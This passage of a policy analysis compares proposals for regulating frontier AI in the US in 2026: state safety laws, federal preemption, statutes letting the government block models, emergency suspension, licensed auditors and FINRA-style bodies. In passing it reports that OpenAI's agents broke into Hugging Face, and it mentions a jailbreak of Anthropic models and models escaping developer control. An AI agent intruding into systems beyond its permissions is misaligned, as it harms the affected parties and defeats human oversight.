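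Lawyers disagree about how much the differences among states matter. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard. The second view is more persuasive for now, because the three states use the same definitions, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor every year will meet the strictest deadlines in all of them. The patchwork could become a burden if New York's regulator adds its own requirements or if more states pass their own versions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

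### Federal attempts to override the states

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law. To do that, the administration needs a court ruling, a valid federal regulation or an act of Congress.

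States continued to enact AI laws after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review notes, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. But developers can't be sure these laws will last, because both the House and Senate drafts of a federal AI law would override state laws. A developer preparing for its first Illinois audit in 2028 might be spending money to meet a requirement that Congress abolishes before then.

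The states have made some allowance for federal rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Officials in all three states can also let developers follow a federal reporting scheme instead of the state's if it is at least as strict and, in Illinois, also includes independent audits. A federal guidance document could qualify, so Congress might not need to pass a statute. These provisions would make it easier to move to a single national system without leaving a gap.

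### An EU recall compared with the June order

None of the state laws gives officials a power like the one the Commerce Department used in June 2026, when it restricted two Anthropic models by letter. The closest equivalent is an EU recall:

| | EU recall | June 2026 export order |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases | Effective as soon as the letter arrived |
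| Evidence | The Commission must state its exact grounds, and can test the model first | The letter did not explain why the restrictions were needed |
| Decision-maker | The European Commission | The Commerce Secretary |
| Appeal | General Court, then the Court of Justice on points of law | Federal court, but without most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency |

If the Commission had told Anthropic on 12 June that it intended to withdraw the models, the ten working days would have ended on 26 June, the day the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic might have had time to block the jailbreak and show that its fix worked before customers lost access. But if the jailbreak was as dangerous as the administration claimed, attackers would also have had those two weeks to exploit it.

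The Commission could shorten or skip the notice period in an emergency, so a European developer could also lose a model suddenly. The Commission would then have to hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. US federal officials had no such duty under the export rules.

The Act also does not specify precisely when the Commission can recall a model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not repeat this condition for a recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires any such measure to be proportionate, but the Act sets no test score that would trigger a recall. The Commission both investigates and decides the case, so the developer gets an independent judge only if it goes to court.

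Going to court does not suspend the recall. The developer can ask for a suspension, but it must show that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges rarely accept that financial loss alone is irreparable. If a model loses 4 per cent of its earning power every week, as in the earlier example about court delays, a year off the market would cost about 88 per cent of its lifetime revenue. A developer's best chance would therefore be to persuade the Commission before the recall.

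## Proposals for a statute that lets government block a model

No American federal statute gives officials a power like the EU's recall, though several proposals in Congress would create one. A law that did no more than let the Commerce Secretary block "dangerous" models would give orders like the one of June 2026 a firmer legal basis, but it would not make oversight more predictable. Developers could plan for the use of this power only if the statute also specified which companies it covers, which dangers count, who tests for them, what finding justifies a block, how long officials have to decide, and how a developer can challenge the decision.

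### The proposals and their status

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal in June. Under OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June, the government's testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could only recommend changes. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

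Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out several ways for government to block unsafe models. The company published it on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department restricted its models. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the broader case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework. He argues that transparency laws were enough while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but that models' hacking abilities now justify compulsory tests. He wants the government to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

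Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June. Within seven weeks, on 23 July, they introduced its core in the House as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The Senate has made less progress. Talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). They disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests, according to Stan. Also on 29 September, a Republican objection stopped a bill for mandatory review from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, who has promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican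 objection*). Earlier that month, the Republican John Kennedy failed to get unanimous consent for an "AI Emergency Button Act" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). One senator can defeat a request for unanimous consent, so these failures are weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

Two stronger proposals appeared at the start of December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them with the revised FRONTIER Act:

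| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | Company proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, or a court at the agency's request | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government | Revised by Trahan, a Democrat |
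| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval every release needs | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |

Unlike the House draft of June and the Senate draft of September, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Developers hoping for a single set of national rules would instead face federal rules on top of the state ones. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

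### Which developers and which dangers

Anthropic's framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test matters because a well-funded new company might train a dangerous model before it earned anything.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and then sorts developers by size. A "very large" developer has had revenue above 5 billion dollars and spent at least 10 billion on AI development over three years. Only these developers would face an outside assessment of whether their safeguards were adequate.

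Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the July text gives them no power to lower them. This is probably backwards, since dangerous models take less computation to train as methods improve. The bill handles timing better. A new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations, so the law would not change for a developer in the middle of a launch.

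Anthropic lists four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Officials could not use a closed list like this to block a model for its political answers. They also could not use it to block a model that was good at designing chemical weapons, unless someone amended the list first.

The FRONTIER Act defines danger partly by the size of the harm, using the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws. The model must also have contributed to that harm in one of several ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

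Small differences in wording could decide cases. In June, Anthropic's main defence was that other public models could do what Fable 5 had done. The July text seems to support that defence, because it counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". But a separate exemption for public information covers only information that people can find outside foundation models, the large general-purpose models that Anthropic and its rivals sell. A court would have to decide whether a rival's chatbot makes dangerous help "publicly available".

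### What officials would have to find

Under one option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could act against a developer only in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found that a model, even with its safeguards, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

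A developer can check most of this before launch. "Significant" is still vague, but someone outside the agency has to make the finding, and officials could not substitute their own view of the risk. The drawback is that a lenient evaluator could prevent the agency from acting, because officials who thought a favourable report was wrong could challenge only the evaluator's qualifications, independence or access. The company proposing this limit would itself benefit from it.

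The agency could seek fines, or stop a developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. It could restrict a model already on sale only in extreme cases, so customers would rarely lose a product they had built on.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act asks a different question, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In symbols, the safeguards are acceptable if

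B > q × H,

where B is the expected benefit, q is the chance of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 500 billion dollars. A model with expected benefits of 20 billion would pass if q were below 4 per cent, and one with expected benefits of 100 billion would pass at anything below 20 per cent. The most useful models could therefore be the most dangerous, even if the people at risk got few of the benefits.

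Nobody can estimate q precisely enough to apply this test to a close case. Two assessors who put it at 3 and 5 per cent would reach opposite conclusions about the first model. The sponsors may have meant the definition as a guide to judgement rather than a calculation, but then it would leave the assessors a lot of discretion.

The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The standards could become quite precise once officials had published them. The Secretary's power would remain close to discretion unless the final text defined "unacceptably".

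The Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care instead. According to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could have demanded proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would slowly learn what counted as reasonable from the cases in which the Secretary was not satisfied.

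### Deadlines and silence

A statute also has to cover what happens if the agency does not finish its review on time. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could then release its model without penalty. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not release the model until the agency approved it.

Suppose developers submit 30 models a year, each review takes 30 days, and CAISI has two teams that can each review one model at a time. They can finish about 24 reviews a year. With automatic release, six models a year would be released untested. With compulsory approval, the queue would grow by six models a year, and after two years a newly submitted model would wait about six months for its review to start. A third team would solve the problem in either case, so CAISI's budget may matter more than which default the statute sets.

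Khan objects to automatic release because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. For example, the agency might get a single two-week extension if it explained the delay in writing. The review period should also start only when the developer has handed over everything the testers need. Otherwise a developer could submit an incomplete file and wait for the deadline to pass.

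A deadline matters less if the agency cannot block anything. Khan describes the evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint as effectively a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, and could still face liability for severe harm. Khan thinks this would work for most of the framework but not for the worst risks, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe cannot undo it. The blueprint's advantage is that no single official could hold up a product for a bad reason.

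### The hearing and the judge

Anthropic's framework offers two options for court review. Under one, the agency would have to sue and persuade a judge before imposing any remedy. Under the other, it could act first, and the developer could seek expedited review. The Senate draft would also have let a company challenge a block in federal court.

The choice of who has to sue mostly determines who bears the burden of delay. The model normally stays on sale until the judge decides if the government has to sue, but stays off the market if the developer does. A case as long as Anthropic's in California could then cost the developer most of what the model would have earned. A developer might sensibly accept a much stricter safety test in exchange for keeping its model on sale during the case, though the public would then bear the risk if the model was dangerous.

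The statute must also tell judges how closely to review a decision to block a model. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which would have made the June order very difficult to challenge. A blocking statute without such an exemption would let a developer argue in court that the evidence did not support the decision. The FRONTIER Act's July text also requires officials to invite public comment before making regulations.

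Anthropic would also require the government to hold equally capable models to the same standards. This could help a company that suspected retaliation, because it could point to a rival's equally capable model that was still on sale. A First Amendment claim would require it to prove that officials acted because of something it said.

### Emergency suspension

This procedure is little use if attackers are already using a model to shut down hospitals. Officials then need to act the same day, and the law has to limit them after they have acted.

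Several proposals would let the government block a model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, House members from both parties introduced a "kill switch" bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Anthropic would allow provisional measures that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them.

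Emergency powers should apply when serious harm is likely before the ordinary procedure could finish. The FRONTIER Act's July text defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" more loosely, as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present for years without harm being close, so an official could call almost any dangerous model an emergency.

If officials had to give written reasons with the order, the developer could start fixing the problem immediately, and officials could not come up with a better justification later. If part of the evidence was classified, a judge could read that part in private and the developer could get a summary.

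When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends a certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to challenge the claim of an emergency before a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which must rule within five days. An AI statute could use the same periods and have every suspension expire after 14 days, the usual limit on a federal court order made without hearing the other side. At the 4 per cent weekly loss used in the earlier example about court delays, a mistaken suspension would then cost about 8 per cent of a model's lifetime revenue. Any renewal should need a judge's approval, because otherwise the official could avoid the limit by signing an identical order on day 15.

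According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary the emergency power almost immediately, while most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. This is a problem because the Secretary could halt models before the government's safety standards applied to anyone. The bill could easily require a stricter emergency test or quicker court review during those months.

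### June 2026 under a blocking statute

Suppose Congress had already passed a law with the limits just described. The agency must share its evidence before blocking a model, except in an emergency. A suspended developer has 48 hours to go to court, the judge has five days, and the suspension expires after 14. The events of June might then have gone like this:

| Date | What happened | Under the imagined statute |
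|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launched both models | It also publishes its tests and an independent evaluator's opinion of the safeguards |
| 11 June | Amazon told officials about a jailbreak | The agency sends Anthropic the report and asks CAISI to try the technique on rival models |
| 12 June | Officials telephoned Anthropic, then ordered it to cut off foreign users | The agency either opens an ordinary case with the models still on sale, or suspends them and gives written reasons |
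| 13 June | Both models were offline | Anthropic asks a judge to lift any suspension |
| 18 June | Both models were still offline | The judge must rule by today |
| 26 June | Approved organisations regained Mythos 5 | Any suspension ends unless the judge has upheld it |
| 30 June | The department withdrew the controls | A restriction still in force must rest on a court ruling |

The biggest difference would have come in the first two days. CAISI could have tested Anthropic's claim that other models gave the same results, and officials would have had the answer before they decided, or would have had to explain why they could not wait for it. If officials had suspended the models anyway and lost in court on 18 June, customers would have regained access 12 days before the department withdrew the controls.

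The statute would have left the main disagreement about the jailbreak to a judge, who would have had to decide, with little experience to go on, how much a small breach in the safeguards revealed about the chance of a large one. Many judges would defer to the agency, as the D.C. Circuit did in the Pentagon case.

The result might also have been worse for Anthropic. If CAISI had found a way to use the jailbreak to reach Mythos's full hacking abilities, a court could have kept both models off the market well into July. A suspension under this kind of law would have cut off American users deliberately, rather than as a side effect of a rule about foreigners.

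Under the narrowest version of Anthropic's framework, the government probably could not have acted that week. Amazon's report was not one of the required evaluations, so officials would have had to wait until Anthropic or its evaluator reached the same conclusion. That seems too restrictive, because outsiders will often be the first to find a flaw in a released model. The law could let the agency order a new evaluation within days of receiving a credible report.

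Congress would also have to decide whether the government could still use its older powers to withdraw a commercial model for safety reasons. If it could, a Commerce Secretary who disliked the new law's deadlines could bypass them by sending another export-control letter.

### Lessons from aircraft and medicines

Amodei prefers to compare AI oversight with the FAA. Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show that the design meets published safety standards. If the design has a novel feature that the standards do not cover, the FAA can write "special conditions" for it, usually after inviting comments. This lets the agency respond to new features without a general power to refuse designs. An AI agency would need a similar procedure for a model with an ability that no existing test measures.

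The FAA's standards draw on about a century of engineering and accident investigations. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks and record the load. According to Khan, there are still no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and even tests for hacking and biological weapons are unsettled. This is a reason to license only against dangers that officials can measure reasonably well, and to add others as the science improves.

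Drug approval shows how long government review can take. Amodei estimates that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Clinical trials take up most of that time. The Food and Drug Administration normally aims to finish its own review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application, and since 1992 it has charged companies fees to pay for more reviewers. Even ten months would be far too long for AI. At a weekly loss of 4 per cent, a model would lose about 83 per cent of its lifetime revenue, compared with 16 per cent for a 30-day review.

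An AI agency would therefore need enough testers to start work the day a model arrived. Khan calculates that the June House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. He thinks staff would be a bigger constraint than computing power, because AI companies can pay them far more. The agency would also need secure computers and security clearances to use classified evidence. But there are only about five frontier developers, so a fairly small agency could test every important model itself.

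Regulators in both industries keep monitoring products after approving them. The FAA orders repairs when a fault appears in service, and drug regulators collect reports of side effects. AI needs this monitoring at least as much, because users find new jailbreaks within days of a release. But it doesn't work for open models, because no agency can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. Any block on an open model therefore has to come before publication.

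### Capture, politics and incumbents

The FAA also shows the risk of relying on the companies being regulated. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI agency would also depend heavily on the companies it oversees. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with developers, and Khan warns that a neutral law based on benchmarks the industry wrote would in practice be an industry regime.

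The companies know things the government needs, so shutting them out would produce bad tests. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. Rules on staff moving between the agency and the industry would also help, though strict ones would make it harder to hire the few people who can do the work.

Political control may be the more immediate danger. In November, officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). All three bills in Congress would put the new regulator in the same department, whose Secretary signed the June letter. A statute could not make such officials impartial, but it could require them to show a judge their test results before blocking a model. That would make it much harder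 to block one because of a grudge rather than evidence.

New companies have a different worry, the cost of the audits and evaluations, which Khan calls a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the frontier. If they cost 50 million dollars a year, that would be 1 per cent of the budget of a developer spending 5 billion, but 5 per cent of the budget of one spending 1 billion.

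The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that they tied coverage to large research budgets so that smaller companies could keep building. This protects small companies, but not one whose research budget is about to reach the threshold. The government could help such a company by charging fees in proportion to revenue or by paying for its first evaluation. The existing arrangement is not much better for newcomers, because the large developers have reportedly read the secret review framework and others have to guess its contents.

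### Whether anyone would have to be safe enough

A developer could comply with many of these proposals and still have poor safeguards, because the safety plan it wrote for itself might be too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no American law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders to have the government set binding standards.

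The objection was slightly too strong even then, because Anthropic's framework would let an agency seek remedies when an evaluator found a significant risk despite the safeguards, which indirectly tests whether the safeguards are adequate. The FRONTIER Act's July text defined acceptable safeguards and had outside organisations assess them, but Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards.

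The SAFE AI Act would answer the objection by requiring models to meet the government's standards. It would also go beyond blocking individual releases by letting CAISI limit how fast developers' models grow in capability and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Those standards do not exist yet. A developer reading the draft in December 2026 can tell that somebody will judge its safeguards, but not whether its current safeguards would pass. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by requiring the agency to publish its first standards, with tests that developers can run themselves, before the Secretary's ordinary power to block a release takes effect.

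## Licensed auditors and industry standard-setting bodies

Published safety standards would give developers little certainty if a Commerce Secretary could rewrite them after a quarrel with one company. Several proposals would therefore have someone outside government write the standards, check compliance, or both. Some would license private auditors, and others would create an industry body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Developers would usually pay these overseers and a government agency would supervise them, so they could become too lenient with the companies or too obedient to the president.

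### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball worked out an early version before joining the White House as an adviser. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme that works like this:

1. A private organisation applies to a government commission for a licence. It must show technical and legal expertise and independence from the industry.
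2. The organisation publishes safety and security standards, and a developer that wants certification applies to it.
3. The organisation certifies the developer if it meets the standards, then audits it every year.
4. While the developer is certified, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models cannot sue it for damages, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. If the developer stops complying, the organisation can take away this protection.
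6. If the organisation ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence. Every developer it certified then loses protection.

Ball thinks developers would join because the alternative is uncertain. Without such a scheme, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would decide how careful a developer should have been, and only after someone had suffered harm. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, since victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A legislature that found full protection too generous could limit it to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

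The last step is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, and it does give them a good reason to avoid a lax one. But it also makes a careful developer depend on the conduct of rivals it cannot inspect. Revoking one licence might leave half of the frontier developers unprotected, so a commission could easily be too afraid to do it.

Ball's scheme protects developers from lawsuits but does not restrain the executive branch. Even if Anthropic had been certified, it could have received the same export-control letter in June 2026, although it would have had an outside audit to show officials.

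States have begun to take up the idea. According to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it. A California bill closer to Ball's design failed in 2026.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover developers based on how much they spend on AI research or computing, regardless of which models they build. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved its answers by using more computing power after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the training threshold in California's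 vetoed bill, SB 1047.

Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation it used to generate artificial training data, or count repeated computation twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Two states could adopt the same compute threshold and still disagree about whether it covered a model.

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the law would cover a developer's whole business once its annual spending passed the threshold, without the developer having to apply. This would include risks that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the duties should be, so they leave the sanctions open too. Coverage would be predictable because a finance department can forecast its research budget fairly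 well. The weakness is that a company with a modest budget might still train a dangerous model, for instance by copying a stronger one.

Ball returned to the subject in a June 2026 essay, "What Should Be Done". SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises the plan. Congress would turn the state laws on safety frameworks into federal law. Each developer would publish its framework, and a private auditor would check whether the developer followed the framework and how the developer controlled the use of AI to build better AI. The government would certify auditors, much as it licenses accountants, but would not review models itself.

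Willison (2026) quotes Ball's warning that "every week of delay" takes time from the short period when a new model is most profitable. Ball had an interest in the matter because he was about to join OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), though he said the views were his own.

If the federal version kept the state laws' fines, an auditor's report could supply the evidence that state officials now lack. In February, Ball described in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* how the Midas Project, within 24 hours of a model's release, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law. He did not judge the accusation, because he was advising an organisation studying the law. He complained that the two sides argued on the internet because there was nobody they both trusted to settle the dispute.

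Checking a company against a framework it wrote itself is still circular. A commenter on Hyperdimensional's *What if the hardest disagreements around frontier AI are not technical* says that Ball concedes this and expects frameworks to converge as companies gain experience. The commenter suggests that auditors meanwhile look for profitable things a company chose not to do for safety reasons, since a permissive framework would produce no record of such decisions. The idea is clever, but a company could invent profitable plans just to reject them.

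### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his approach from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In a 2023 paper with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, she proposed "regulatory markets". The government would decide what results it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. A developer would have to choose one, pay it and obey its rules, but could later switch to another. The private regulator could penalise the developer, and the government could take away the licence of a regulator that did its job badly.

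Competition should push regulators to find cheaper and better ways to test models. But the government has to be able to tell good regulators from bad ones. It could compare them on common harms such as fraud by counting cases, but comparing them on catastrophes is much harder. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a lax one lets it rise to 1 per cent. The lax regulator would still have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. The government would therefore have to judge regulators mostly by their methods, so it would again have to decide what good methods are.

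In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) also proposes a national register of frontier models. A developer would tell the government in confidence how much computing power and data it had used, what tests it had run and what dangers it knew about. It would not have to pass any test to register. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, which would give foreign developers a reason to register too.

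The government could also suspend a model's registration if it found a serious enough risk, and customers would then have to stop using the model. So a developer could easily predict how to get a model registered, but not what would get its registration suspended, unless the statute also set out the grounds and procedure for suspension.

### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under government supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA.

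FINRA drafts its own rules and sends them to the SEC, which usually invites public comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself. If FINRA's staff accuse a broker of breaking a rule, a FINRA panel hears the case. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

In a July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for an AI body of this kind. Under the plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

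Thomas (2026) gives the most detailed design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Any domestic company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the body. The company could vote for the industry's board members, but independent board members would outnumber the industry's by two or three. Its models would have to pass safety tests before use, even inside the company, and the body's staff would audit how the company trained and monitored them.

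If the staff found a violation, they would first try to agree on a remedy with the company. A company that disputed the finding could get a formal decision, then appeal to the board, the supervising agency and a federal court. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests, while the agency would keep the power to suspend a model already in use or impose a large fine.

Thomas expects companies to write rules faster and more expertly than officials would, but to stop once they meet the legal minimum. The agency could therefore demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas accepts that Congress could give an ordinary agency similar flexibility, but doubts it would pay civil servants the roughly $1 million a year that good AI engineers earn.

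### Separating standards from testing

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose three authors include former AI officials from the NSA and NIST, accepts the FINRA model as reasonable but would divide the work. Only money from outside the industry would fund the writing of safety standards. Companies could fund shared testing tools, because everyone would benefit from comparable results. Organisations with a record of serving the public, such as the research institute RAND together with a civil-liberties group, would run the tests.

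This would stop companies from paying for a convenient definition of "safe", but, as the paper acknowledges, it would not create a reliable way to measure safety. A certificate can also go out of date when a developer updates a model.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) favors modeling AI oversight on accounting. The accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973, which operated as a club for 25 years. In 2001, after pressure from the SEC, reformers separated the standard-setters from the industry. Members became full-time, gave up their posts at firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009, a group of public regulators gained a veto over who sat on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

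For AI, a similar board would write the requirements, and separate auditors would check each company against them. A developer would know the standard before its audit and could not write an easier one for itself. Without such a board, the auditors that six companies have promised to engage by the end of December 2026 will check the companies mainly against their own standards. But accounting standards bind companies because governments require them to comply, and Congress would have to require AI developers to comply too if it wanted sanctions for a failed audit.

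### Auditors who need to please their clients

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid agencies to rate their bonds, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. Analyses from the Council on Foreign Relations and LawAI both raise a similar concern about AI. A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one. There are so few frontier developers that an auditor might lose half its income if one client left after failing an audit.

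An auditor gains from being lenient if

F > q × V,

where F is the profit it would lose by failing the client, q is the chance that leniency will cost it its licence, and V is what the licence is worth. Suppose F is 20 million dollars and V is 200 million. Leniency pays unless q is at least 10 per cent. If the government revoked licences only after disasters, q would usually be far lower. Officials could raise it by repeating a random sample of audits each year and punishing auditors who had missed something obvious.

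The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill for licensed verifiers, would bar a developer and the auditor checking its framework from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar payment that depends on the result (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). These rules are sensible, but an auditor could still hope to be hired again next year. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, emphasises that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice.

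LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a strong reason to check carefully. This works best for losses that an insurer can afford, because once a loss is large enough to bankrupt the insurer, a larger one costs it nothing more.

The simplest remedy may be to have an agency, rather than developers, choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. Thomas proposes a levy on companies that sell computing power, partly so that no single developer could threaten the budget of the body it would fund. However, an agency that assigns auditors could send a hostile one to a company the president disliked.

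Industry bodies can also be too strict, because large developers might support tests that new rivals could not afford. Thomas would therefore let the supervising agency, rather than the members, decide who has to join.

### Why the president can control the supervisor

Congress used to protect some agencies from political pressure by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended this protection for most of them on 29 June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held 6–3 that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, and it overruled the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning that the commission exercises executive power and "must therefore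 be controlled by the Chief Executive".

Roberts gave the Federal Reserve and the federal courts as examples of offices that do not necessarily have executive power (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The same day, the Court ruled that the administration should have let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). But an agency that licensed auditors or fined AI companies would resemble the Federal Trade Commission much more than the Federal Reserve.

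This affects every design that relies on a federal supervisor. The president could dismiss the members of Ball's commission, for example, if they refused to revoke a certifier's licence. Ball also wanted Congress to appoint some of the members, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) would probably prevent that at federal level if those members exercised significant authority.

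Thomas would make the private body itself independent. Its board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This should work if the body is truly private. But in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes, because Congress had created it for public ends and the government permanently controlled most board appointments. Congress would have to avoid giving the government similar control over the body's board.

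### How much power a private body can have

The Constitution also limits the power Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission decided. Courts have generally accepted self-regulation when the private body works under an agency that makes the final decision.

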